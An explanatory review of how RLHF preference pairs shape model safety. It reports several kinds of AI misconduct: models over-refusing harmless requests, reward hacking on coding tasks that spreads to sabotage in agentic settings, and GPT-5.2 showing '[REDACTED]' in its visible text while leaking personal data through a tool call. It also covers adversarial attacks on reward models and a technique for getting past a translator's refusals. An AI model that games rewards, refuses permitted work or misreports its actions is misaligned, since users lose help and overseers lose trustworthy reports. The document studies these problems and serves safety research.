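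Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, who labeled single steps as good, neutral or unsafe. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The initial examples all moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model wrongly learned that going past the goal, further that way, was even better. The first queries chosen to maximize predicted reward landed in the far corner, where the user's labels corrected the mistake. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on labels from ordinary behaviour entered it 75% of the time.

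A search for the highest reward doesn't require the reward models to be uncertain, so it can find confident mistakes that uncertainty rules miss. If the models overrate heavily hedged medical advice, as in the earlier example, the search will produce more of it, and a labeler can then reject it. Reinforcement learning also optimizes for high reward, so the search is likely to find the mistakes that the policy would learn to exploit.

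It would not find responses that score too low, such as frank advice that the reward model wrongly penalizes as rude, but a query for the lowest reward might. In a car-racing game, leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt performance most, because unsafe driving was otherwise rare in the data. The evidence for the highest-reward queries is weaker, since leaving them out of the navigation task did no harm as long as the method kept the other three kinds of query.

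### Training against reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied a similar idea to language models. They use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a language model that writes bad responses to which a target reward model gives high scores. The adversary's reward is

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the score from another reward model. If the target scores a response below its average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the adversary gets a large penalty instead. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that the target scores at 1 and the other model at −2 earns 21. If both models score it at 1, it earns −9.

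Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models this way. In 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked for the three models, human judges agreed that the adversary's response was worse than the one it had outscored. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

They then turned the successful attacks into preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response was an above-average one from the SFT model, and the rejected response was the adversary's. Adding about 1,000 such pairs and retraining the reward model let a policy keep improving on its starting point for two to three times as many training steps. Adding more pairs made results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The whole procedure takes about three times as much computation as ordinary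 RLHF.

Like many active learning rules, this method relies on disagreement, but it generates new responses instead of choosing from those a policy already produces. In one test, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data. Their disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality on the SFT model's responses (−0.05), in line with Gleave and Irving's results. On the adversary's responses, the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement between even very similar reward models can help identify poor responses when the text is strange enough.

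Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary can still miss a response that every reward model overrates. If both models overrate hedged advice, the adversary gets no reward for writing it. Building the second model on a different pretrained base should help, as with ensembles. ReQueST's search for high scores doesn't need a second model, but a person has to label what it finds.

Automatic labels could teach a model values that labelers don't share. If the target reward model gives a frank answer a high score and the other reward model gives it a very low one, the method would add it to the data as a rejected response, although labelers might have preferred it. This risk is hypothetical, since the examples Bukharin and colleagues report are plainly defective, but it would grow if developers used the method to look for subtler failures.

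*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a more targeted search, in which a language model rewrites the lower-scoring of two responses to improve it on a named attribute. If the attribute were candour and the improved response still scored lower, the pair would expose the problem.

### How caution spreads

Pairs from harmful requests can teach a model to over-refuse, or decline safe requests because they resemble dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

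The weighted-sum model from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose every harmful request in a dataset contains alarming words, and labelers prefer a refusal to a compliant answer 95% of the time. The score for refusing could come from a weight on refusing in general, on refusing requests with alarming words, or on refusing harmful requests. The pairs determine only the sum of the three weights, and gradient descent starting from zero makes them equal.

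The next table shows the predicted chance that labelers would prefer a refusal. It assumes that when a request is safe, labelers actually prefer a refusal only 5% of the time, whatever the wording.

| Requests in the training pairs | Ordinary safe request | Safe request with alarming words | Harmful request with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmful and ordinary safe | 5% | 50% | 95% |
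| Harmful, ordinary safe, and safe with alarming words | 5% | 5% | 95% |

Ordinary helpfulness data corrects the general preference for refusals but doesn't teach the model whether to refuse the Python question. To teach the model to distinguish unsafe wording from actual harm, the data also needs safe requests that look unsafe, with the refusal as the rejected response. Pairs from LMArena, where voters usually reject refusals, would be a poor substitute because many of those refusals were justified.

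OpenAI ran into this problem in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024), which added human comparisons about safety to a much larger helpfulness dataset. The labelers had months of experience and detailed instructions, and they were supposed to collect four responses of widely varying quality for each prompt. The first model trained on this data got a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers traced this to the pairs for safe requests, too few of which contained a refusal that labelers had ranked low. With those pairs, even entirely correct labels could have taught the model to refuse everything.

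### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

How often models over-refuse varies widely. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from earlier generations. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look risky as well as harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
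|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A model can therefore be safe and still refuse few harmless requests, like Qwen 2.5 7B, or fail at both, like Airavata. This result doesn't rule out a trade-off when a developer adjusts a single model, because the 21 models also differ in size, data and training methods.

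Merely mentioning a group seemed to trigger some refusals. On another test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, the related Llama 3 8B declined to say anything that might be discriminatory. Pairs in which group names appear mostly in hateful requests could teach this behavior, though the audit didn't examine the models' training data.

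Newer models do much better on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models and found that scores on the classic over-refusal tests were close to the maximum. But a fixed list of prompts can become easy while models still refuse other harmless requests. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) therefore generates harmless prompts that are hard for each model and combines them into a benchmark of 450,000 prompts. This is an adversarial search for needless refusals instead of harmful answers, and a developer could use the results to build pairs in which a helpful answer beats a refusal.

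Such prompts are most useful for training alongside similar harmful ones. XSTest, an older benchmark, matches safe requests with unsafe ones that have the same structure. If each request has its own preference pair, labelers should prefer the refusal for the unsafe request and the other response for the safe one. A rule based on wording alone then can't predict both labels. The table above shows why this should work, but none of the experiments described here compared matched requests with the same number of ordinary safe ones.

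### Building the missing contrasts from rules

Mu and colleagues' main method, rule-based rewards, deals with the gap by writing the missing responses. They begin with short statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it apologises, judges the user or complies with the request. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

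$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers set the weights using four generated responses to each of 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these might include an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a harmful answer. The written rules determine their order, and training adjusts the weights until each better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse ones, where possible. Labelers choosing between these responses would have seen contrasts that were probably rare in HH-RLHF, such as a good refusal next to a judgmental one. The researchers needed human labels for only 518 responses, and they used those labels to refine the instructions for the language model that judges the statements.

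They compared this method with the human safety comparisons, after correcting those for the problem in the first run. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data or method | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
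| Helpfulness comparisons and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards produced a slightly less safe model but avoided most of the over-refusal. The developer still has to choose a balance between safety and over-refusal, because in other tests, changing the ratio of harmful to safe prompts during reinforcement learning reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

The rules also define an excellent refusal. For most harmful requests, Mu and colleagues wanted a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, without judging the user. Bai and colleagues hoped for a model that explains the harm and tries to change the user's mind. Under rule-based rewards, the developer, not the labelers, chooses between these two kinds of refusal.

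## Which safety-relevant behaviours are missing from the pairs?

A developer who knows about a gap in the pairs, such as a lack of low-ranked refusals, can write prompts or responses to fill it. Other gaps are easier to overlook because they involve situations labelers seldom see or failures they can't recognise.

Arguments about missing behaviours often merge three claims: that a behaviour is absent from the pairs, that the model behaves badly in that area, and that the absence causes the bad behaviour. A developer can check the first claim by reading the data and the second by testing the model. To check the third, the developer has to retrain the model on changed data while keeping everything else the same.

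The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. A model can behave well in an area without any pairs, either because it generalises from other pairs or because it already behaved well after SFT. It can also behave badly on subjects the pairs cover. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that rank two responses correctly, then reverse the ranking after rewording that keeps the meaning. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model correctly scored a reply suggesting deep breathing above one saying it was glad the user enjoyed drinking, but reversed the ranking when GPT-4o paraphrased both. GPT-4o kept replacing the words that most affected the scores until the ranking changed, so casual rewording would probably do this less often. Still, a missing subject can't explain the mistake, because the reward model ranked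 the original pair correctly.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

The preference datasets described so far consist mostly of conversations. Many models now also work as agents, which carry out tasks over several steps with tools such as a code editor or an email account.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether safety training for chat carries over to agents; Dubiński, Betley and colleagues summarise the results in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The models had learned to reward hack, getting high scores on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. This narrow habit led to much broader misbehaviour, including sabotage, an effect known as emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but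 up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, some of which used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

This fits the idea that safety training works best on prompts like those it contains. But the comparison alone doesn't show that agentic pairs would have solved the problem. The models had learned to reward hack on coding tasks, so their misbehaviour may have been strongest in similar settings.

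Dubiński and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can misbehave much more often in one setting than in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, then asked it open questions such as how to make a quick buck. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system prompt with instructions to write each answer as a Python string, the share rose to 22.3%.

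Labelers who compared this model's answers to ordinary questions would therefore rarely see the behaviour, but with the Python instruction they would see it often enough to penalise it.

Safety data from chat can nevertheless help in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. With the Python instruction, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, but this was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

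MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a remedy that does not change the safety pairs. During reinforcement learning, an added instruction tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but is less likely to associate hacking with being a bad assistant. When they tested the model without the instruction, misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. Adding the instruction to recorded attempts afterwards and using them for supervised fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment, especially in agentic tests.

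Inoculation can leave a model with hidden triggers for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, using a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later tested the model on unrelated questions with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they may not predict how well inoculation works in reinforcement learning.

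Tools alone can also change a model's behaviour. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports substantially more violations when models had tools, even on prompts they refused as text-only chatbots. This comparison isolates the effect of the tools but doesn't show whether the models' preference data lacked tool use.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) comes closer to testing the cause by adding the missing kind of pair. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record.

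To build the pairs, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task. An AI judge scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Two attempts at the same task formed a pair if their scores differed by at least 2. Plaut then used DPO on half the tasks to train four open models that had already been through their developers' safety training, and tested them on the other half with a different judge. These are averages over the four models and both judges, for the stronger of two training settings:

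| Pairs used for DPO | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Differ in helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Differ in safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Differ in safety, then in helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Differ in the average of both scores | 2.13 | 1.67 |

After training on pairs that differed in safety, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new dose. The second row is a useful control because its pairs came from the same attempts at the same tasks. Pairs from the right setting improved safety little unless the two attempts differed in safety. Most of the improvement remained after later training on helpfulness.

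Plaut did not inspect the pairs that the models' developers had used, so the experiment doesn't prove that a gap in those pairs caused the original failures. Adding pairs can fix a failure that had a different cause.

Safer models were also less helpful, even though some attempts in the data were both safe and helpful. Plaut leaves the reason open, but the rule for selecting pairs may have contributed. In Plaut's list of typical scores, an agent that gathers information before acting gets 3 for both safety and helpfulness, while one that refuses gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. A pair of these two attempts has no gap in safety and a gap of only 1.5 in the average, so neither kind of safety training would include it. The combined data would also leave out most pairs that compare a careful success with a reckless one, because their averages differ by 1 to 1.5. Requiring a smaller gap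 would let the combined data include these pairs and could show whether DPO can teach safety and helpfulness together.

### Languages with little preference data

Public safety data is mostly in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) developed a way to produce harmful test prompts in other languages without the translating model refusing. Their method replaces the harmful words in an English request with placeholders, translates the harmless template, and then fills the placeholders in the new language. Filling the same placeholders with harmless words gives a matching request that a model should answer.

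They expanded 200 English requests into 60 languages and used an AI judge to score the answers of open models. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers after translation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
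| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |

The refusal figures may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that called a request harmless.

Olmo's results are consistent with having learned to refuse mainly from English examples. But Llama was less safe in English than in translation, and Qwen was safe in nearly every case. So a model can answer safely in a language even when preference data in that language is scarce. Replacing generic terms with local groups, events or organisations exposed some more failures but lowered the average rate of unsafe answers for most models.

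Several causes could explain why safety often transfers badly between languages. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and list causes including a shortage of preference data from native speakers, uneven pretraining data, and the failure of a model's internal representations of harm to carry over. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data but only 20% in those with little. Either a lack of pairs or poor pretraining could produce that difference.

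*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports correlational evidence that harmful prompts in other languages are only weakly connected to the representations that models use for safety in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method by Liang and colleagues that needs no new pairs in the affected language. It edits a small share of a model's weights and reduces successful attacks across eight languages. If safety can improve that way, a lack of pairs in the affected language can't be the only obstacle.

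In training experiments, Neuwinger and colleagues found that their multilingual prompts made models more resistant to attacks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This is some direct evidence that adding safety data in the missing languages helps, but safety data can include example answers as well as preference pairs.

Tests of refusal may also understate the problem. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing multilingual benchmarks measure safety by whether a model refuses or complies. They can miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous premise without giving any forbidden instructions.

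### Errors that labelers can't see

Sometimes the two responses differ in a way that matters, but the labeler can't see the difference. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its visible text while sending the actual personal data through a tool call. A labeler who saw only the text would think the model had protected the data. If the other response had in fact protected it, the pair would contain a safety-relevant difference that the label wouldn't reflect.

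Hidden errors do more damage when they make a response look better. Suppose one response is correct and cautious, while the other is wrong but confident. Labelers notice the error 30% of the time and then always choose the correct response. When they miss it, 80% prefer the confident one. The correct response therefore wins

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on such pairs learns to prefer the wrong answer slightly. Labelers would have to notice more than 37.5% of the errors before the correct response won most comparisons.

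Pair selection can help if the developer writes both responses in the same confident tone, because labelers who miss the error then have no reason to prefer either. Labelers choose the correct response 65% of the time in these pairs, although they are no better at finding errors. This doesn't work if labelers never notice the error, because their labels split evenly. They then need more information, such as a record of the tool calls, the results of running the code, or a source to check the answer against.

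*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that labelers may penalise vague statements less than specific ones because vague statements are harder to prove false. A specific answer gives a labeler more chances to find a mistake, so training could reward a model for giving vaguer answers.

### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much reward models depend on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made counterfactual pairs, which are meant to differ only in that feature. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than comparing one rewrite with the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

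For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%. People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often, but AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

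The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is small compared with the reward models' error, so the language models they were built on may also have contributed to it.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected response, and the original chosen response stayed the winner. They fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs together with some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell by 6.9 percentage points, to 32.5%, but the results varied widely:

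| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Unlike the test pairs, these training pairs don't isolate one feature. For example, the rejected response is flattering, but it is also worse for whatever reason it originally lost. A reward model that already recognises the better response can predict the label without learning anything about flattery. Pairing the chosen response with a flattering version of itself would better isolate flattery.

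In the added pairs, the response with the feature was also always the rejected one. That helped with jargon and vagueness, which the reward models had overvalued. But the reward models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, so further training against flattery moved them away from the human majority. To teach a reward model to ignore flattery, a developer would also need pairs in which the better response flatters the user. A developer might reasonably want a model to flatter less than labelers would like, but the model would then be learning that value from the developer rather than the labelers.

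This experiment supports the third claim for some features, because changing the pairs changed what the reward models preferred. The original data had plenty of jargon but too few pairs in which the jargon-heavy response lost. The ordinary pairs that the researchers added at the same time may account for part of the improvement. The researchers measured the reward models' choices, so the size of any effect on a language model trained with those reward models is uncertain.

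### A thousand pairs from one domain

It's also hard to tell from a list of subjects which gaps matter, because pairs about one subject can affect what a model learns about others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two strong reward models on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice. In every pair, the chosen response gave plausible but harmful advice and the rejected one gave sound advice. They matched the responses for length and hedging and had a different model write the test pairs, so that the reward models couldn't rely on one writer's style.

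The Llama-based reward model at first scored the sound response higher in every test pair. After training on harmful medical advice, it scored the harmful response higher in 86% of pairs from seven other domains, including law, sport and home repairs, and after training on harmful financial advice, it did so in 97%. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points. The safety score fell from 96.3% to 85.3% with the medical pairs and to 89.8% with the financial ones, so a developer who relied on the benchmark could easily underestimate the damage.

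A control experiment separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of narrow training. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was chosen. It still preferred sound advice in about 90% of the test pairs, but the gap between its average scores for sound and harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3. Training on either kind of pair made the model's internal representations of sound and harmful responses much more alike, but only the harmful pairs also shifted them enough to give harmful advice the higher score.

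The effect was weaker on questions that were less like requests for advice. On eight open-ended questions, the reward model preferred a harmful response in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. These rates were 21% and 68% for a question about making a quick buck, but 0% and 3% for one about historical figures.

Language models were also harder to corrupt than reward models. After DPO on the same pairs, Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmful response a higher probability in about 70% of cases, up from 25%, but for Qwen3 8B the share rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. None of the 800 answers sampled from the DPO-trained models was misaligned. A model's preference between two finished responses can therefore change a lot before the model starts to write harmful ones.

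These results show that pairs can cause changes far outside their own subject, so we can't reliably predict how a model will behave on a subject just because the pairs leave it out. If harmful medical pairs can change a reward model's judgment of home repairs, sound pairs might improve it too. Plaut's safety pairs did improve behaviour on new tasks, but those tasks came from the same benchmark. Puri and Prakash tested harmful preferences and politeness, so it is still largely unknown how far the effects of beneficial pairs spread.

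### Tracing a failure to its training data

Checking all three claims requires access to the training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) had that access in *Chunky Post-Training* because the developers of the model they studied, Tülu 3, released all of its training data. They noticed that the model sometimes denied true facts. For example, when they asked it what year Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he hadn't.

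Murray and colleagues traced this to about 250 SFT examples that asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Every answer corrected the user. The data had too few questions of the same form about real inventions, so the model learned to react to the wording of the question instead of whether its premise was true. They then trained new models with different numbers of each kind of example. Removing some of the corrections made the false denials less common, and so did adding answers that accepted true facts. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

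Deleting examples therefore worked here, although it had almost no effect on the unwanted Gemini behaviours that Google DeepMind studied. But this experiment also changed SFT examples. Among the studies of missing safety behaviour, Plaut's gives the clearest evidence that adding a contrast to preference pairs changes a language model's behaviour. Bharadwaj and colleagues give similar evidence for reward models. Neither study shows how much of a commercial model's bad behaviour comes from gaps in its developer's pairs.

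Murray and colleagues also found many cases of odd behaviour in leading models from late 2025, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. In one, a Gemini model coolly analysed a seriously ill user's dilemma. They could trace causes only in Tülu 3. Leading companies publish little about the pairs they use. Outsiders can show that a leading model fails with tools or in Yoruba, but if they conclude from this that its pairs lack those situations, they are assuming that such gaps cause the failures (the third claim) in order to prove that the gaps exist (the first).
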